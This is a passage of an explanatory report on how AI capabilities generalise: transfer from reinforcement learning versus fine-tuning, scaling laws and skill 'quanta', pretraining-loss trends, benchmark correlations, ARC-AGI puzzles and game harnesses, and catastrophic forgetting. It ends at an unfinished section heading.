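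These results look much more favourable than those of Hu and colleagues, possibly because the two studies started with different models. Reinforcement learning on almost any task may teach a pretrained model to work through problems carefully. A model that already does this has less general skill to gain, so more of what it learns may be specific to the training tasks. The studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to confirm this.

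### Learning from attempts or from worked solutions

In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, fine-tuning on worked solutions worsened performance in mathematics, while reinforcement learning improved it. But reinforcement learning went through its prompts 15 times, and fine-tuning went through its examples only three times.

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model with 4 billion weights on the same 64 programming problems, one by fine-tuning on reference solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. They compared the versions at points where each solved about 70% of the training problems, so that neither had an advantage from learning those problems better.

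| Test problems | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| Same problems, in another programming language | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| Same problems, told as a different story | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Different problems of the same type | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| Recent problems chosen without matching | 22% | 20% | 34% |

The gains from fine-tuning disappeared as soon as the story changed, but reinforcement learning helped even with unmatched problems. However, when the team compared versions that solved only about 40% of the training problems, fine-tuning did better in the other programming language. A variant of fine-tuning that used the model's own correct solutions also preserved more distant transfer, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from learning from the model's own attempts rather than from the reward.

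In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Only the reinforcement learning stage improved their results on standard mathematics tests.

Fine-tuning can still protect skills that the data cover. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one of their starting models on records of agents acting in three of the four environments. When this model later trained on the box-pushing puzzle, its shopping success fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Without the fine-tuning, it fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But the fine-tuning data did not include the puzzle, and the fine-tuned model's success on it fell from 14.1% to 9.0% after shopping practice, while puzzle success hardly changed without fine-tuning.

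### Small experiments and frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and many used only a few environments. Leading laboratories train much larger models on far more tasks, so their results could be quite different. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better, but they compared only four families of models, and the results were erratic. In one family of programming models, scores outside programming changed by +3 points with 3 billion weights, −23 with 7 billion and +24 with 14 billion.

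Barber and Denain report that frontier laboratories build or buy training environments such as copies of shopping sites and spreadsheet programs. The first environments covered mathematics and code, and demand is now growing for ones that cover office work such as filing expense reports. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, so half of $1 billion would buy between 250,000 and 2.5 million tasks.

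The interviews do not show which tasks any laboratory uses in training, in what proportions, or how its models perform on the kinds of work it left out. Even the companies that sell environments do not always know how their customers use them.

A frontier model may therefore have broad ability because practice on many tasks produces skills that transfer widely, or because that practice covers so much ordinary work that little transfer is needed. Only tasks unlike any in training could distinguish these explanations, and outsiders can't identify such tasks without knowing the training set. Laboratories pay for spreadsheet environments, which is weak evidence that coverage matters, because they would have less reason to do so if practice on mathematics and code transferred fully to spreadsheets. However, they may be paying for a final improvement in reliability.

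## What scale adds to breadth of ability

Frontier models are much larger than the models in most transfer experiments and train on far more text. Larger models with more data predict text better and usually score higher on tests in many subjects. Simple formulas describe the improvement in prediction well, but breadth of ability tracks that improvement much less regularly.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or computing power. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, the loss falls along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For a model with N weights, the simplest form is

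loss = A × N^(−α)

where A and α are constants. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found an α of about 0.083 for six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Making such a model ten times as large therefore lowers its loss by about 17%. The next tenfold increase removes 17% of a smaller number, so the absolute gains shrink.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how pretraining loss is calculated, with the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so a probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. The pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens.

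Because the loss is an average over tokens, the same fall can have different causes. Suppose one token in 100 belongs to the answer of a sum. A model that learns arithmetic might cut its loss on those tokens from 2.5 to 0.5, which lowers the average by 0.02. Slightly better guesses about common words could also lower the average by 0.02, without adding any new ability.

### Many separate skills, one smooth curve

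Michaud and colleagues proposed a model of how scale could add skills one at a time and still produce a smooth curve. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill. The scaling law then follows in four steps.

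1. Rank the skills by how often the training text requires them. Assume that the share of tokens requiring skill k is p(k) = k^(−(α+1))/ζ, where ζ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1.
2. Let the average loss on those tokens be b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards.
3. When the network has learned the first n skills, its loss is a on the tokens they cover and b on the rest. The overall loss is therefore a + (b − a) × (the sum of p(k) for all k above n).
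4. That sum is roughly the area under the curve of p(k) beyond n, which is n^(−α)/(αζ). So

loss − a ≈ (b − a)/(αζ) × n^(−α)

If α is 1, the most common skill covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%. A network with ten skills lacks the skill needed for 5.8% of tokens. With 100 skills the figure is 0.6%, and with 1,000 it is 0.06%. Going from 100 to 1,000 skills makes the network far more versatile but affects only about one token in 200, so a large gain in breadth can come with a small fall in loss.

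If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills, n, grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for size is α. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each skill, n grows with the amount of data to the power 1/(α + 1). With α at 1, a hundred times as much data gives only ten times as many skills. With Pythia's exponent of 0.083, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

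Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input specified a subtask and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to determine whether three bits specific to that subtask contained an odd number of 1s. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, generally earlier for more common subtasks, but the average loss fell smoothly, following a power law.

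The results on real text are less clear. As the Pythia models grew, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The team suggests that predicting most tokens requires several skills. But we would also expect gradual improvement if skills were not discrete at all, so this observation does little to support the theory. The largest Pythia model also missed the fitted line, and the team left it out when measuring the exponent.

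The theory also implies a limit to what scale can do. It ranks skills by how often the training text requires them, so it gives no reason to expect a larger network to learn a skill that the text never requires.

### Skills that build on other skills

Frequency alone can't determine the order of learning if some skills make others easier. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) therefore add a second factor:

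time to learn a skill ∝ conditional complexity / demand

Demand for a skill is the share of examples that require it, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. The function x⁸, for instance, is much easier to learn once the network has learned squaring, because squaring x three times produces it.

Suppose squaring has a complexity of 10 and appears in 10% of examples, so it takes 100 units of time to learn. If x⁸ appears in 2% of examples and has a complexity of 40 when learned from scratch, it takes 2,000 units. If knowing how to square reduces that complexity to 4, x⁸ takes only 200 more units, so a network that learns squaring first has both skills after 300.

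Minniti and colleagues also found that the mix of data can determine whether a network builds on earlier skills. They trained a network on pairs of logic tasks in which the answer to the "child" task depended on the answer to the "parent". When child questions were only slightly more common than parent questions, the network learned the parent tasks first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the child tasks first, apparently without using the parent tasks.

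Skills arranged in this way can still produce a power law if specialised skills become rarer fast enough as their number grows. In the team's artificial tasks, the measured exponents for network size were within 6% of the predictions. The exponents for data were off by 10–27% and depended on which part of the curve the team fitted. Nobody has yet tested the theory on a large language model.

If skills depend on one another, a developer may need broad data even to teach a narrow skill. Minniti and colleagues cite work by Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) in which broad training provided the prerequisites for a narrow skill that builds on others. Common skills would then make rare ones learnable, whereas in the original model the two only compete for weights and training time.

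### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the tests. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, steady improvement per token looks like a sudden gain. A model with 50% accuracy per token scores about 0.1%, one with 80% scores 11%, and one with 95% scores 60%.

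This explains some jumps but not all. In the experiment with 500 subtasks, Michaud and colleagues measured loss, which reflects partial improvement, and it still dropped suddenly on each subtask. Both sides agreed that average loss falls smoothly, so the dispute was about individual abilities.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

Developers rarely publish the pretraining loss of their leading models, but OpenAI did in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of his loss figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a typical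 probability (geometric mean) of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

The curve bends sharply in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published, leaving out its internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, the decline should slow if computing power grows steadily.

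One possible explanation for the steep part of the curve is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the steep rise reflects a backlog and may not last. gw offers this as the default explanation until a better one is found, not as an established fact.

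The measurement may also be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison between them, although that change came long before the bend.

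Models with similar loss can differ in measured ability. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although their losses differed little. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

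The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows the same thing for the whole field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was falling only slowly at that time.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR research note suggests that this may be because models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it doesn't reflect how much the model gains from reasoning at length before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note has had less review than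 the group's usual reports.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because their data and units differ.

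OpenAI's figures are further limited as evidence about breadth because they come entirely from the company's own code. A model could improve greatly at predicting code without improving as much at law or medicine. Loss also doesn't indicate which abilities will appear. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the earlier curve.

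### Computing power and better methods

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power or by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures better methods by how much less computing power they need to reach the same level of ability. A new method that needs a quarter as many operations has an efficiency gain of 4. A developer who adopts it and also uses ten times as many operations gets a result that would take 40 times as many operations with the old method.

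Better methods include both better data and better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two separately by combining the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data sets of each year. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because comparing losses would have been unfair when the training data differed. Over the whole period, the efficiency gain was 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better model designs.

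These models were tiny by current standards, and some methods help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer gave about a sixfold efficiency gain at 10¹⁵ operations and a 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷. The extrapolated gain is about 91-fold at the scale at which researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated the value of designs that only help in large models.

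It also means that there is no single correct way to divide the credit between a method and scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts the method and then scales up ends with the same model as one who scales up first, but the method seems to have added 10% to efficiency in the first case and quadrupled it in the second.

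Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in the capabilities of recent frontier models, though computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Kaplan has access to the internal figures, but outsiders can't check this judgement.

Better methods may also raise ability more than they lower loss. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress on practical tasks such as software engineering was equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 4.5 each year. The estimate for loss alone was somewhat below 3, partly because developers had turned their attention to reinforcement learning and better data. The paper presented both numbers as guesses.

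### Why test scores rise together

Models that score well in one subject tend to score well in others. The link might be much weaker if scale and better methods added skills one subject at a time. Epoch AI compared how models ranked on different benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 in another passage of the same analysis), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

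Principal component analysis looks for patterns like this in many tests at once. Here are invented scores for four models on three tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Office tasks | General component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 30 | 25 | −20 | +5 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | −10 | −10 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 50 | +10 | +10 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 75 | +20 | −5 |

The average on every test is 50, so the analysis starts by subtracting 50 from each score. It then finds the pattern of weights that accounts for the most variation. In this table, that pattern weights all three tests equally, which produces the general component. Model D is 20 points above average on this component and model A is 20 below.

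The analysis then repeats the search on what is left over. The second pattern has a positive weight for mathematics, zero for coding and a negative weight for office tasks. Model C's mathematics score is therefore 50 + 10 + 10 = 70, and its office-task score is 50 + 10 − 10 = 50.

A component's importance is its share of the total variance, which here is the sum of the squared distances from 50. The general component accounts for 3,000 of the 3,500 squared points, or 86%, and the second component accounts for the other 14%.

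Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the benchmarks that made up most of the component, the weights ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics test to 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may have made the scores look somewhat more alike than they are.

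The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" after seeing this result, but the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

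### One general ability or many that improve together

A large first component could mean that one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" possibility. It could also mean that models have many unrelated abilities and developers work on all of them because customers want them all, which Epoch AI calls the "contingent" possibility. Both would produce nearly the same table of scores.

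Progress over time can create a correlation between unrelated abilities. Suppose a company releases two models a year, one specialised in mathematics and one in coding. In the first year, each scores 25 in its own subject and 15 in the other. In the second year the scores are 55 and 45, and in the third 85 and 75. Within any year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, but across all six models the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.83.

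Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. One of the tests it uses, METR's time horizon, includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would remove most of this effect. But some pairs of tests have only five models in common, so few would be left to compare.

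The choice of tests matters too. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". These cover a small part of what people do, and developers work hard on the first three. Tests also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that people design benchmarks around current models. Progress on several measures may then speed up at the same time because the measures share the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

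Contamination could have a similar effect. Public tests and their close copies can end up in training data, as the Alice puzzle probably did, and newer models have had more opportunity to train on them. The newer models' scores would then rise on many tests at once, even if their abilities were no broader. Outsiders can't measure how much this contributes, because they don't know what the models trained on.

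Some evidence points to a shared ability. Early large language models, which had only learned to predict web text, did well on many language tasks where specialised models had previously done best. Developers had not worked on each of those tasks separately, so separate projects improving at the same time can't explain the result.

Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments to be stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is, though still indirect. The transfer experiments with small models are more direct, and in them the effects on other tasks ranged from large gains to large losses. The most plausible reading is therefore that pretraining provides a good deal of shared ability and developers add much of the rest one area at a time.

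The balance between general ability and separately trained abilities affects what further investment will achieve. If most abilities need separate work, models can keep improving in every area, but only as long as developers can pay for data and training in each. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. If one general ability explains the scores on ordinary tests, models that do well on those tests should do well on this one too. Such a benchmark is hard to find while training data are secret.

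## How well models learn unfamiliar tasks during use

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to consist of tasks that no model has practised. Chollet designed the first one in 2019 to measure intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must infer from very little evidence. The tasks require only "core knowledge", such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist when they move, so knowing many facts should give no advantage.

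### Two versions with fixed puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. For example, every red shape might drop until it touches a blue line. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

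In 2020, the best program solved about 20% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scaling up pretraining helped little. Scores rose when developers built reasoning models and when competitors used test-time training, which briefly trains a model on each puzzle's examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 for 20 cents per task. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, whose system had to run offline, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2.

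These scores probably overstate how well models learn new tasks. A developer can have a model write puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, and can repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC-AGI uses. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Such a small model is unlikely to have broad abilities, so a model can probably learn much of what the test requires from specialised training.

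### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win, and the official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

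The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate programs. Random play had to win less than once in 10,000 tries, except on the introductory levels.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation keeps another 110 private, and these are harder and deliberately different. It uses 55 of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and the other 55 for its competition.

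### The action-efficiency score

The score for a level compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a human reference, h:

level score = (h/a or 1.15, whichever is smaller)²

If the reference is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises a model that tries moves until something works. Thinking and calls to software tools don't count as actions.

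Later levels have more weight. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human reference | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 132% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not solved | 0% |

The weighted average is about 43%. A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels solved, here 10/15, or 67%, so the model can't make up for an unsolved level by being very fast on the others. The technical report's text gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares 1.15, which gives the 132% in the table.

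To set the human reference, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game once, without training. The reference for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who solved it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people solved it.

People who got stuck do not affect the reference, and a game could qualify even if only two of the ten finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that each game was solved by some people, not necessarily by most. A typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

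### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the test came out, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model keeps. The "provider adapter" also preserves a model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

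| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the standard scores for the three later models come from Faisal. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but it must be the adapter, since the standard score is lower.

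Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had published the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

A model that does well on the fixed puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 may still do badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.8% on the games, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.4%. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap in game scores, but the gap still fits the earlier finding that a model's success on one kind of unfamiliar data doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

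### Why the harness matters so much

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple-looking games and found two causes in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and its brief notes about them, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also removed the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 40 frames fill that space, while a person takes around 50 actions to complete one level of a public game.

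OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The effect was even larger for Astra, and thinking time alone doesn't explain it. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the adapter. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, compaction or some other feature of the adapter must explain the difference. In the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort (17.5%), perhaps because it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps.

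There is a good case that the adapter removes a flaw in the test. The human testers could remember their reasoning from earlier moves, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move faces a harder task than they did. OpenAI's two settings give the model no information about the games, and developers didn't invent them for this test.

However, ARC Prize has reasons to keep the standard harness. It believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it, deciding for itself what to write down. It also told OpenAI, in a reply that The Decoder reported, that leaving out provider-specific settings makes comparisons between models fair. Finally, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model carries from one move to the next.

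Some harnesses clearly add outside help. A harness built by a team at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation takes this as evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to new games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 95–99% for models that wrote each game's rules as a program and tested it against what they observed. These scores cover only the public games, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with another model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% with Claude Opus 5 in its own agent system.

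Preserving a model's reasoning is more like giving it an ordinary memory than a strategy for the games, so the adapter score is fairer to compare with human performance. The standard score is more useful for comparing models, and it also measures how well a model takes notes. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that models are getting better at taking notes too.

### How Astra played

With the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. The median includes only people who solved the level, so it is almost the same as the score's human reference. The 96% figure counts narrow and wide wins equally. The score for the same run, which accounts for the size of each difference and the weight of each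 level, was 98.6%.

Astra's notes suggest how it needed so few moves. It described each game in a shorthand it made up as it played, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes to mechanisms it identified by colour number. A model with the rules written in this form can work out what a move will do without making it. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

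ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Another program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. These results are for the model and its tools together, whereas the human testers had no code interpreter or notepad.

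A much smaller model can also learn the games by testing and recording rules. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built around an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics processor. The agent tried short sequences of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training any weights on the test games. This is weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from an unprepared model, because Frieder designed the system for this competition and one of the submissions used weights that reinforcement learning had already adjusted.

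### What the scores support

Astra can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than the median successful person needs. This is harder than fitting a function to examples in a prompt, because Astra has to decide which observations to collect. The result also counts against the claim, in the foundation's April 2026 technical report, that AI models' reasoning was tied to subjects they already knew well and in which training could check their answers exactly.

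That argument could still be right if Astra had trained on many similar games. The foundation warns that developers could generate lookalikes in large numbers, as it believes happened with the earlier tests. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this. Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions, since the private games differ from the public ones, but practice on thousands of lookalikes could teach a model how to approach games of this kind. Astra would still be learning each game's rules, but its score would be much weaker evidence of how well it learns other kinds of unfamiliar tasks. Testing commercial models also means sending the semi-private games to their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks.

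The comparison with people is also uneven. It counts only actions, and a model can think for as long as its budget allows before each one. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. The bonus did not depend on how many actions the testers used, so they had little financial reason to use fewer.

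The games are simple. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal and only a few controls. Much ordinary work has none of these features. A manager who changes a shop's prices also can't undo the change and try again with the same customers.

ARC Prize considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had reached that level, and it notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of discovering rules that a designer has already fixed.

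## Learning that lasts after training

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as it played, but its weights didn't change. Its context held everything it had learned about the game, so it would have to work out the same game again if it started with an empty context.

For experience to last, something has to store it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, covers the options with one formula:

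(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the harness stores outside them (such as notes), e is new experience, and U is the update rule. If the weights are frozen, only s can change. Changing θ during use is difficult because new training can destroy old abilities, and a network that trains for long enough can lose its ability to learn.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

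Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training severely damages a network's earlier abilities. Researchers described it in 1989 in networks that learned one task after another. It happens because the loss for a new task doesn't include errors on the old one.

Take a model with two weights, a and b, which computes ax + by. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 5, and training on it from zero gives the weights (5, 0). Task B has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 1. The model's answer to B is 5, which is too high, and gradient descent lowers both weights equally because both inputs are 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 1/8, training on B goes as follows:

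| Steps on task B | Weights | Answer to B (should be 1) | Answer to A (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | (4, −1) | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | (3.5, −1.5) | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | (3.25, −1.75) | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Many | (3, −2) | 1 | 3 |

The weights (5, −4) would solve both tasks, but the loss for task B is also zero at (3, −2). An engineer could reach (5, −4) by replay, which mixes examples from task A into the training on task B. Freezing the first weight would also work, because training on task B would then lower the second to −4.

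Freezing weights is less reliable in a deep network because the effect of a frozen weight depends on other weights that may still change. *Cortex* (2026) trains information from a model's context into its weights. It reports that freezing alone did not preserve earlier edits, but replay helped substantially.

A model can also lose old abilities when only its prompt is rewritten. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when it rewrote the prompt for biology. The only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks was a form of fine-tuning that pulls the model towards its own earlier answers.

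### How a network loses the ability to learn

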